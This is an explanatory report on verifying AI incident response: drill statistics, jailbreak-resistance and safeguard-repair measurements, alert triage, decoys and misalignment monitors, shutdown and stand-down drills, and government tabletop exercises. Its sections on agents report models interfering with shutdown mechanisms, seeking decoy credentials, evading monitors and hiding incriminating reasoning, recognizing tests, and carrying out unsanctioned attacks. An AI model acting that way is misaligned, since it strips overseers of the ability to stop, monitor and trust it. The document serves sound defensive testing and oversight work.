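Yearly drills can verify little by this calculation. At one drill a year, the perfect run of 29 needed to support the 90% claim takes 29 years. Monthly drills take almost two and a half years to support the 90% claim and almost five to support the 95% claim. Daily automated seeded tests would give a company 59 results in two months, but only on detection. The ten measurements used for machine stopping times would, on their own, support only "at least 74%" at 95% confidence. Ten are enough for engineers because a brake's stopping time varies much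 less than the response time of a person woken by a phone call, and because engineers add tolerances.

All these numbers depend on the drills being independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Suppose a company has five shift teams, each of which either always meets the target or always misses it. Running 29 drills across the five teams then produces only five independent observations. If every drill meets the target, the company can truthfully report 29 successes out of 29, but its evidence supports only "at least 55%", the figure for five successes out of five.

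Repeating a scenario causes a similar problem. Staff who found the spare access key in March will look for it in April, so the second success mostly shows that they remember the first drill. Announced drills are worse, because adding more of them doesn't help. If the duty manager always has the phone ready on drill days, 59 successes provide almost no evidence about an ordinary night. A company that wants to use the table should pick drill times at random, rotate the teams and change the scenario. If staff recognize that an event is a drill, the company should count it as announced.

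The NRC accepts that it may be impractical for every crew to complete a full demonstration each year. It lets one established crew demonstrate the more complex actions in a training cycle, relies on extra available time to cover differences between crews, and expects the other crews to demonstrate the actions eventually. AI developers could do the same. A factor-of-2 margin would allow for slower teams and so make up for some of the drills developers can't run, but it wouldn't help if a team never saw the alert.

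Drill results also go out of date. The current American nuclear standard, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers tracking time limits as well as calculating and validating them. A nuclear plant may keep the same valves for decades, but an AI developer can replace its model, its monitor and half its on-call team within a year. Drills from before such a change tested a different system. A developer running monthly drills may therefore never collect the 59 comparable results it needs to support a 95% claim, and would do better to claim 90%, which it might be able to demonstrate.

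## Tests of whether tripwires fire and stop commands work

A company may need years to run 59 comparable staff drills, but it can test an automatic filter thousands of times in a week. Researchers have therefore published far more on whether tripwires fire than on whether anyone can stop the activity afterwards. The best-measured tripwires are filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

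### Filters against paid attackers

Anthropic's filters are classifiers, models trained to detect dangerous exchanges with the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version, which used one classifier for users' prompts and another for the model's answers. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may discuss. Staff can cover a new threat by rewriting the rules and generating new examples, without waiting for real attacks.

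*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compared four designs. Anthropic paid participants to look for universal jailbreaks, using eight weapons questions that the model should refuse. A weakness counted as high-risk if it got more than five of the questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
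| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one for whatever it flags | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The production version monitors the main model's internal activity while the model writes an answer. If the activity looks suspicious, a second classifier reads the exchange and the system combines the scores from both checks. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the second classifier.

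Participants spent about 1,736 hours attacking this version. They found one high-risk weakness, which took 30 hours, and no method that worked on all eight questions. Participants had found four such methods against the oldest design, after an average of 27 hours each.

Chance could explain the difference between one weakness in 198,000 attempts and 13 in 695,000. At the oldest design's rate, participants would find an average of 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer designs combined. Participants found eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared with almost 19 expected at the old rate, and chance would produce eight or fewer only about once in 200 times. Even this comparison is loose, because Anthropic changed the questions and the payments partway through.

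Paid participants may also be less capable than the attackers a company most needs to stop. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The production version's clean record comes from the same kind of programme, so it may only show that a universal jailbreak is hard to find.

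A count of weaknesses doesn't measure the share of attacks the filter stops. The nearest published figure comes from a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming. With the internal monitor alone, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded at a setting that refused 0.1% of ordinary chats. The monitor also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, so biologists would probably get a disproportionate share of the false alarms.

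The delay is very short because a single alarm cuts off the answer partway through. The user keeps whatever appeared before the alarm. The internal monitor averages its score over a short stretch of text so that one odd word doesn't set off the alarm, and this averaging adds a moment's delay.

### Hours to break, and the time to repair

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards partly by how long its specialists need to defeat them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. For biological misuse, the time required rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) says the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models.

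The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the 40-fold rise as an improvement between generations of models. Davies attributes the gains to effort and investment, and found that a model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance to jailbreaks, so newer models don't automatically become safer. Protection can also vary widely within a single model. One took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests, so a developer's biological result doesn't show how well its model resists requests for help with hacking.

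In 2026, AISI's specialists took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it also worked when the model acted as an agent over many steps, as it would in the hospital-supplier case.

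Six or seven hours of expert work is a modest obstacle for a determined group. In the simplified biological example above, safeguards reduce the expected number of successes by adding 40 days of work to each attempt. If a group can develop a universal jailbreak in a day, the safeguards add only one day, because the jailbreak works on every question until the developer notices and fixes the weakness. The developer has to get the remaining protection from other measures, such as banning accounts, or from a fast fix.

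Figures for repairs are much scarcer than for break-ins. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after AISI's finding, but The Decoder reports that AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The clock for a repair-time target should therefore stop when a retest shows that the repair works, just as containment ends when someone confirms that the old keys fail. If the clock stops when the developer releases an update, the developer can meet its target with a repair that doesn't work.

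OpenAI has since put more resources into finding weaknesses. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of processor time. When someone reports a jailbreak, staff reproduce it, repair the weakness and test again. OpenAI also keeps a rapid-response team on duty around the clock for Astra, its most capable released model.

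The GPT-5.6 cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The number of blocks rises whether the safeguards catch more attackers or flag more innocent users, so this figure doesn't measure the detection rate. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards inconvenience ordinary users and lets them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

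OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison may overstate Astra's advantage. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI built one set of jailbreak prompts specifically to defeat earlier models, so those models' low scores are expected. OpenAI took half the prompts in that set from an attacking model it hadn't used in training, to check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks.

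Attackers can also try more than once. If Astra refused each attempt with an independent probability of 91.5%, the chance that it refused ten in a row would be 0.915¹⁰, or about 41%. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from each refusal. But a tripwire that fires after several refused attempts from one account could catch an attacker before the model helps them.

### Ten thousand false alarms

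Even a very accurate tripwire can overwhelm the people who answer it. Suppose a model handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. The tripwire catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

- true alerts: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- false alerts: 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

Only 95 of about 10,095 alerts (0.94%) are real. The rest are false alarms, because the 0.1% false-alarm rate applies to harmless conversations, which outnumber harmful ones by almost 100,000 to one.

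Alerts arrive at about seven a minute. If an analyst needs five minutes for each one, the company needs about 35 analysts working at all times to keep up. With 30 analysts, the queue grows by about 60 alerts an hour. After three hours, a new alert waits half an hour before anyone opens it, so the company misses a 30-minute triage deadline even though analysts still spend only five minutes on each alert. After eight hours, the wait is about 80 minutes.

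A stricter deadline doesn't help if the company can't hire more people. Ten analysts could keep up only by spending less than a minute and a half on each alert, and they would start closing alerts about real misuse by mistake. The company has to reduce the number of alerts before it sets the deadline.

One way is to have software check each alert before a person does. Suppose a second classifier passes on 95% of the true alerts and only 5% of the false ones. Analysts then receive about 90 true alerts and 500 false ones a day, so roughly one in seven is real. At five minutes each, these take 49 hours, or about six full shifts, compared with 105 shifts for the original queue. However, the second classifier also causes five more missed attacks a day.

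This works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. If the second wrongly flagged the same harmless conversations as the first, most of the 10,000 false alerts would remain. Cunningham and colleagues found that errors overlapped less when they paired the internal monitor with a separate classifier than when they paired two separate classifiers, which helps explain why the production version uses the first pairing.

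Their production version refused 0.05% of queries, which would be 5,000 out of 10 million. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false-alarm rate was lower. The filter refuses queries without waiting for a person to review them, so the queue affects only what happens to the account afterwards.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a trade-off between recall, the share of dangerous activity that a system catches, and precision, the share of its alerts that are correct. Neither measure is much use alone, because a filter can have perfect recall by flagging every conversation, or perfect precision by flagging only a single obvious attack a year.

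The base rate also affects whether to stop a session before the facts are certain. In the earlier calculation, freezing a session was worthwhile above a 1% chance of a real attack, or above 5% after counting the effect of false alarms on staff. A typical alert here has a 0.94% chance of being a real attack, which is below both thresholds. After the second check, the chance is about 15%, which easily justifies freezing the session.

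Organizers who want a realistic triage time should plant their test alert in the normal queue at a busy hour. If they hand it to an idle analyst, they will measure the five minutes of work but not the 80 minutes of waiting.

### The DNA-screening study

The software that checks orders at DNA synthesis companies is also a tripwire, since a match sends the order to a specialist. A Microsoft-led study, *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, October 2025), tested both this tripwire and the response to its failure. The researchers used AI design software to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, such as toxins, and ran them through four screening programs.

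The programs could not reliably detect the altered versions. After their makers repaired them, the programs caught on average 97% of the versions that computer predictions rated most likely to keep the original protein's harmful function.

The 97% figure covers only some of the altered versions. Leaving out the rest is reasonable, because many of them would probably have been harmless, and a program that stopped everything distantly related to a toxin would delay a lot of legitimate research. But the ratings were only predictions, and the researchers made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed versions would have worked.

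The coordinated repair took about ten months. The researchers followed a cybersecurity practice in which whoever finds a flaw tells the affected companies in confidence and publishes only after they have had time to fix it. Ten months would be a very poor response time if attackers already knew about the flaw. Secrecy was part of the protection, and it would have ended if someone else had found and published the same flaw.

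The repair was harder to organize than an update to one company's classifier. Competing software makers had to agree that the problem was real, then change and test their own products, and each DNA company had to install the new version. A drill for this kind of weakness should therefore continue until the DNA companies are using the repaired software. Testers could resubmit a harmless test sequence to each company and record when the last one flags it.

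### Decoys and monitors for agents

A decoy is a more precise tripwire than a classifier because no legitimate task requires an agent to touch it. If an agent uses a fake password left outside its permitted area, staff can be almost certain the alert is real. According to The Vanguard USA, the US guidance of October 2026 suggests placing such decoys, which it calls canaries, to detect agents with unauthorized access.

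After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested its models' behaviour by giving agents its hardest hacking exercises and placing tempting decoys in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. These figures don't measure how often a monitor noticed the attempts or how long anyone took to respond. This kind of tripwire would also miss an agent that misbehaves without touching a decoy.

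Astra's misalignment monitor can automatically stop activity that appears unauthorized. It resembles the chain-of-thought monitoring that OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI warns that the monitor may also interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agents and tasks unrelated to security. Based on retrospective tests, the company believes that the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

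What happens after a stop depends on the product. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be asked to review the action before the task continues. A task that a developer runs through OpenAI's API simply stops. Asking the user makes sense when an agent has exceeded its instructions, but if the user is attacking a hospital supplier, the request lets them resume the attack. A drill should check that activity flagged as possible misuse is not sent to the user for approval.

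A fall in alerts can mean that a model is behaving better or that monitors are catching less of its misbehaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI considers Astra, the newer model, better aligned, and its other tests support that. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and can sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage.

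### Telling an agent to stop

Some agents don't stop when told to. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models simple problems to solve on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism, even when explicitly instructed not to. In the worst case, interference occurred in 97% of runs.

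The wording of the instructions strongly affected whether the models allowed the shutdown. Oddly, they were less likely to allow it when the instruction appeared in the operator's standing orders than when it appeared in the user's message. Companies have since replaced most of the models involved, so the percentages are out of date, but an operator can't assume that a clear instruction in the standing orders will work.

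OpenAI ran a narrower test of how Astra responds when an automatic reviewer blocks one of its actions. Astra could end the task, find a safer alternative, retry a similar command or try to get around the reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. This is encouraging, but accepting a refusal on one action is easier than abandoning the whole task.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, published in November 2026, explains why ordering an agent to stop may not work. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. The order goes to the model, which may not obey. Removing the agent's access instead means changing the harness, the accounts or the network so that the model's next command has no effect.

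| Stopping action | Depends on the model's cooperation | What may continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the agent to stop | Yes | Anything the agent chooses to do |
| End the agent's process | No | Other agents it started, and jobs it has already queued |
| Revoke its keys and passwords | No | Sessions that don't check the keys again, and keys nobody knew about |
| Block its network connections | No | Work inside the blocked area, and orders already sent elsewhere |
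| Cancel queued jobs | No | Jobs that have already run |

Operators usually need several of these actions. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models. In the article's example, an agent has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so somebody has to check whether it is still pending.

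A false confirmation that a system has stopped may be more dangerous than an obvious failure to stop. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system in which an operator withdraws permission to redirect shipments. The main screen acknowledges the order, but a second agent keeps issuing changes through another service. The operator believes the problem is over and stops looking. If the records can't show whether all activity has stopped, the article recommends treating control as unverified and reducing the system's permissions.

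### Stand-down drills

An article in Homeland Security Newswire proposes that organizations run "stand-down drills" before giving agents access to their systems. In a drill, the agents must be working as a team when the organization tells them to stop. It then checks that they can no longer reach the systems and have stopped all activity. The article cites the Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 agents took part, as evidence that testing agents individually can miss what they do together.

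Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, sets out a shutdown drill that would suit a small company as well:

1. An authorized employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a message to a supplier and an account update that wait in a queue.
2. Halfway through, the organizers withdraw the agent's permission.
3. They check independently that the queued actions stopped, that the agent's credentials no longer work and that any tasks it delegated have ended.
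4. They check that the logs recorded what happened.

In this drill, a green light on a dashboard doesn't count as proof that the stop worked. Tsipursky also suggests giving the agent credentials that expire at a fixed time and making every delegated task inherit the same limits. The organizers should still withdraw permission before the credentials expire, because otherwise they can't tell whether the stop worked or the credentials ran out.

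Stopping time is harder to measure for a group of agents. Suppose an operator withdraws permission from ten agents. Nine stop within five seconds, but the tenth has a queued job that runs 20 minutes later. The average stopping time is about two minutes, but the operator hasn't contained the group until it deals with that job. Eurasia Review makes the same point about averages and proposes measuring the time needed to revoke authority across the whole deployment and reach a safe state.

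Stop commands also quickly become less reliable as the number of agents grows. If each agent has an independent 99% chance of stopping on time, the chance that ten agents all do so is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. For 100 agents it is 37%, and for 700 it is less than 0.1%. A company with hundreds of agents therefore needs a way to stop them all at a shared point, such as the network gateway or the service that issues their keys.

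If a shared stop fails, it fails for every agent at once, so a stand-down drill should sometimes disable the main stop beforehand and time the backup. These articles argue for a test but don't report results from one, so they don't give a typical stand-down time.

### Measuring a machine's emergency stop

Machine builders have a much more settled method for testing stops. An engineer attaches a sensor to the moving part, triggers the stop when the part is moving at its fastest, and records how long it takes to stop and how far it travels. The engineer uses the slowest result, as in the ten measurements described earlier. For industrial robots, ISO's safety standard requires manufacturers to state stopping times and distances at about a third, two thirds and all of the robot's maximum speed, load and reach.

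Testing at full speed matters because stopping distance rises with the square of speed. With steady braking, the distance is:

d = v² ÷ (2a)

Here v is the speed and a is the rate at which the machine slows down. The delivery robot in the earlier example travels at 1.5 metres per second and stops in one second, so it covers 0.75 metres while braking. If someone removes its speed limit and it reaches 3 metres per second, the same brakes take two seconds and 3 metres to stop it. A test at the normal limit would therefore show only a quarter of the braking distance at the higher speed.

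Engineers should test the local button and the remote command separately. At the higher speed, a remote command that takes half a second to arrive adds another 1.5 metres before braking starts, and if the network sometimes takes five seconds, the robot travels 15 metres first. They should time each test from when someone gives the order until the sensor shows that the machine has stopped, because a "stopped" message from the control software may only mean that the software received the command.

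The test should also include the conditions that make stopping hardest, such as a heavy load, a downward slope, a wet floor or worn brakes. Finally, someone should reset the emergency stop and check that the machine stays still until it gets a separate command to start.

### What seeded tests leave out

A company can count a tripwire's false alarms by reviewing what it flags on a normal day, but the attacks it missed don't appear in the queue. In a seeded test, the organizers can count the misses because they know exactly what they planted. That count is accurate only for the kind of activity they planted.

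As the DNA study shows, a screening company that tested its system with unaltered toxin sequences could have recorded an excellent detection rate while remaining vulnerable to altered ones. Tests of AI safeguards have the same problem, and they go out of date faster. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems, so a test using the previous year's attacks would have given too favourable a result.

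Developers can partly compensate by giving testers more help than a real attacker would have. The Frontier Model Forum says many developers provide privileged access, such as higher usage limits or the model's weights, to get a cautious estimate. It also suggests exercises in which one team attacks while another defends and monitors. Unlike a fixed set of planted alerts, the attackers can change their approach when their first attempt fails.

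Models can also recognize a test. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent it had placed in an isolated environment identified the institute by name, reconstructed part of its research history and inferred who one of the human operators was, despite precautions against this. An agent that can work out who is testing it may behave differently during the test. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its own results and cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

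Astra never went after the decoys in OpenAI's test, but in AISI's simulations it carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These results don't contradict each other, because the two tests looked for different kinds of misbehaviour. Still, anyone who had seen only OpenAI's results would have expected Astra to do better than its predecessors in AISI's simulations too.

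If a model recognizes a seeded test and behaves well, the organizers don't learn whether the tripwire works. They can avoid this by replacing the model with a simple script that replays recorded misbehaviour, such as connecting to a forbidden address. A network monitor should react to the script as it would to the model. For a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, the organizers also need to replay recorded reasoning.

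Staff can also recognize tests, either from the calendar or from patterns in the planted alerts. These may all come from one test account, arrive in office hours or use the same imitation password. An analyst who has learned the pattern will handle planted alerts quickly but real ones no faster than before. Organizers can check for this by comparing how long staff spend on planted alerts and on real alerts of the same severity.

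Frequent seeding also affects the detection rate it is meant to measure. In the example of 10 million conversations, 95 of the day's 10,095 alerts are real. Planting another 100 would roughly double the number worth reading, and analysts who find something more often are likely to look harder. The detection rate measured that month would then depend partly on the planted alerts, and could fall again if the company stopped planting them.

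## What tabletop exercises have found

Seeded tests can show whether an alert fires, but not whether its recipients would agree on what it means or know whom to call. Governments have used tabletop exercises to try to find that out.

### The American exercises of 2024

On 13 June 2024, CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts attended the four-hour exercise at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the arm of CISA that plans with industry, led it.

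CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reported that 15 companies took part. CISA named 13, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Palantir and several firms that sell security for AI systems. Anthropic and Google weren't among those it named. The FBI, the NSA and the Departments of Defense and Justice also took part, and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed.

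The scenario was a three-module cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. CISA withheld the details from reporters at the time but has since published the script. Each module has discussion questions, desired outcomes and "injects" (news that organizers give participants as the scenario unfolds), according to *AI Preparedness/Resilience*, a notice from WaterISAC, the body through which American water utilities share security warnings.

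One aim was to settle what counts as an AI incident. Clayton Romans, the CISA official in charge of the JCDC, told CyberScoop that the term could mean an attack on an AI system or a threat to something an AI system had created. He also wanted AI companies that were new to this kind of planning to share a vocabulary with the firms CISA already worked with. If one company uses "AI incident" to report tampering with its model and another uses it for any hack in which the attacker used a chatbot, CISA can't tell from the term what help either needs.

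The exercise also helped CISA learn whom to contact at each company and the companies learn whom to contact in government, as Romans explained in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. This result is modest but useful. In the water-plant case, the developer's most important step after freezing the attacker's session was a phone call, and finding the number could easily have taken ten minutes.

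A participant from the security company Palo Alto Networks described the exercise as simulating the compromise of a critical AI system. The hospital-supplier case only partly fits that scenario. There, the model is uncompromised and working normally for a paying customer, and the developer has to decide whether to cut that customer off. Staff could be well prepared for hackers breaking into their model without ever having discussed that decision.

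Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second exercise. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, it tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. Testing the draft before publication was sensible because the people who would have to follow it could still get it changed. About 150 specialists took part across the two exercises.

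CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, having planned it for the end of 2024 as the "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook". CISA describes it as a guide to how companies can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities, and what CISA may do with that information. It leaves each company to decide when to suspend a customer or shut down a model.

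CISA promised to update the playbook regularly. It addressed the subject again in October 2026, in the voluntary guidance it wrote with NIST and the NSA.

There is little public evidence that the 2024 exercises worked. CISA announced the first one the day after it took place and quoted ten company representatives, all favourable and several from firms that sell AI security. CISA didn't say in the announcement how many participants knew whom to call at the start, or what any company changed afterwards.

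The exercises were also small by CISA's standards. Its Cyber Storm VIII exercise, which wasn't about AI, ran for three days with more than 2,000 participants from about 200 organizations, according to CISA (2022). If everyone worked eight-hour days, they spent about 48,000 hours on it in total, compared with about 200 hours for the first AI exercise.

### Ministers and a fictional model

RAND Europe, a policy research institute, ran three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a national crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the sessions.

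The exercise had two rounds. In the first, criminals were using a fictional frontier model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable model with openly downloadable weights and few safeguards.

The new rival model removed the leverage the government had in the first turn. A government can press FlowGPT's developer to suspend accounts, admit only approved users or hand over records of who asked for what. None of this affects a criminal who has downloaded the rival model. The government can still warn likely targets, strengthen their defences and work with other countries, which helps against both models.

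The main finding was that, without agreed thresholds for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, officials spent the start of the crisis debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Criminals attack companies every day, so ministers had to decide at what pace and scale the attacks stopped being routine. The analyst in the hospital-supplier case faced a similar question at 08:04 but settled it in 11 minutes. A cabinet has more people to convince and usually less information about the attack.

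A government could settle part of this argument by setting a numerical threshold. Suppose a country's hospitals, water companies and power suppliers together suffer an average of four serious cyberattacks a week, each independent of the others. The government agrees to convene ministers after any week in which the number of attacks reaches the threshold.

| Agreed level | False alarms at the usual rate | Average wait if the rate doubles to eight a week |
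| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 attacks in a week | One every 20 weeks | Just under 2 weeks |
| 10 attacks in a week | One every 123 weeks | About 3½ weeks |

The lower level would call ministers in on a false alarm two or three times a year. The higher one would do so less than once every two years, but would take almost twice as long to reveal that attacks had doubled. Officials can debate that choice beforehand, and during the crisis they only have to check the count. One gang may hit five hospitals through the same software, so real attacks aren't independent and false alarms would be more common than the table suggests. The government would also need a separate trigger for a single devastating attack.

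A count of attacks doesn't show whether a model helped with them. The officials could not reliably assess FlowGPT's risks themselves and had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them. They wanted government to have its own technical experts and regular information from developers, and suggested that public funding and procurement could give it leverage to get that information. Access to the information would be easier to arrange before government paid for the model than during the attacks.

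In this scenario, the government was the developer's largest public supporter and also had to act against it. Restricting FlowGPT meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a strategic national asset. OpenAI's 2023 framework recognized that business pressure could distort a company's safety decisions, and ministers in the exercise faced a similar problem from political pressure. A company therefore can't assume that leaving the hard decision to the government will avoid the problem.

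National agencies also hadn't assessed how exposed their infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so the officials couldn't tell which systems to protect first. Proposals for protecting them ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on critical systems. Restricting access would do little in the second turn, but simulated attacks would help in both turns and provide some of the missing evidence about exposure.

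Participants found it more useful to give the most exposed organizations specific, practical information than to issue a broad public warning or stay silent. For example, water companies can act within minutes on a message to disable a particular remote-access tool, while a general alert about AI-enabled attacks would mostly worry them.

Cooperation with other countries posed a harder choice. Sharing threat intelligence only with trusted allies protects it from adversaries but leaves other countries exposed, and attacks launched from those countries may continue. Officials wanted international arrangements they could activate quickly, because negotiating after the crisis had begun was too slow. Gomez and colleagues proposed criteria for international escalation that could form part of such an arrangement, but participants would still need an institution to apply them.

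These findings partly reflect the script. RAND wrote the government's support for FlowGPT into the story, which helps explain why officials found it awkward to act against the developer. The debate about thresholds also depends partly on the kind of crisis RAND chose. If the first inject had reported that a city had no drinking water, ministers probably wouldn't have debated whether this was routine. The finding about thresholds therefore applies best to crises that build up from many ordinary incidents, which is a plausible course for criminal misuse of a model.

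The agreement across three countries is some evidence that the problem isn't limited to one government, but it is weaker evidence than three independent exercises would provide, because all three groups worked from the same scenario. The UK AI Security Institute helped develop a programme that found that governments need their own capacity to evaluate AI models. That recommendation may well be right, but the institute had reason to favour it because it evaluates AI models for a government.

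The exercises don't show that agreed thresholds would have produced faster decisions either, since no group had any. A future series could easily test this by giving half the groups a one-page threshold and recording how long every group takes to reach its first decision. Organizers should also check whether the faster groups made worse decisions.

### The companies' private exercises

Companies disclose less about their exercises than governments do. On 9 October, Axios reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe.

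Only OpenAI confirmed anything on the record. A spokesperson said the company holds preparedness exercises in which "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The exercises OpenAI describes sound like tabletops. They might be part of the programme the company recommended in its 2023 framework, which called for at least one safety drill a year. But OpenAI doesn't say how often the exercises take place, who attends, whether they cover stopping a model, or what it has changed as a result. An outsider can conclude that OpenAI discusses emergencies, which is less than the 2023 framework led readers to expect.

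The rest of Curi's account relies on unnamed sources, who expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water. The cause could be a swarm of agents that escapes from a company's test environment, or a person who finds an unexpected way to misuse a released model. Many industry insiders told Axios they expect such an event within six to twelve months.

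Not all security specialists share that expectation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a related warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called it "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. A company that agrees with Notch can still reasonably hold an exercise, because an afternoon of discussion is a small effort compared with the harm an unlikely disaster could do.

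Most of the reported planning is about politics. The planners assume that Democrats will do well in the midterm elections and quickly try to shut AI down, but that fear of harming the economy will hold them back. The work focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies can influence the laws that follow a catastrophe.

This kind of exercise starts after containment has failed. It may help a company get through the hearings, but it doesn't help anyone respond faster when an incident begins. Curi's report doesn't support the idea that the companies had been rehearsing how to stop runaway AI, though a reader could easily get that impression from Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which retells the story with the emphasis on runaway AI.

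A real campaign that Curi mentions would make a better containment scenario. Someone allegedly used DeepSeek and other Chinese models to help steal the records of tens of thousands of bank customers in South Korea, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell them. Organizers could give one team only the bank's records and another only the requests about selling data, and see how long the teams take to realize they are dealing with the same person. If the Claude team suspends the account and closes the case, the stolen data is still for sale and the bank may not know about the theft.

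### Biological and physical scenarios

The JCDC and European exercises dealt with cyberattacks, and a tabletop discussion leaves out most of what determines how a cyberattack turns out. The format suits biological misuse better. Once a filter has blocked or missed an answer, much of the remaining response is people deciding whether to trust a user, whether to disclose private messages and whom to tell, and they may have days to decide.

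A biological tabletop could begin with a reviewer who reads a blocked request from a university account and finds three earlier requests that the filter allowed. The organizers ask whether the reviewer would suspend the account, and who could overrule that decision. Someone playing a police officer then asks for the user's name, and a company lawyer asks what evidence justifies giving it. Next, the organizers announce that a DNA seller has reported an unusual order from the same university. If the participants can't say who at the company is allowed to speak to the seller, they have found a gap that would also exist in a real incident.

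The laboratory supplier, the police and the health authority should send the people who would respond in a real incident. If one of the developer's employees plays all three, that person will tend to make them as cooperative as the developer hopes they are. The exercise would still not show whether the filter works, which requires a seeded test.

Tabletop exercises are least suited to physical hazards, because designing an emergency stop requires measurements that a discussion can't supply. They are more useful higher on the escalation ladder, where people decide whether to suspend a fleet of machines, tell the regulator or let the machines return to work.

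*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants acted as the cabinet-level Principals Committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response for the American government. In an exercise like this, participants can discuss whether to ground every drone of one type, but they can't learn whether a drone would obey the order to land.

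### What a discussion can measure

Tabletop exercises are good at exposing unclear authority, because organizers can ask who decides and see whether two people answer or nobody does. They reveal missing contacts in the same way. Either weakness can add an hour to a real response, and fixing it may only require revising a page of the plan.

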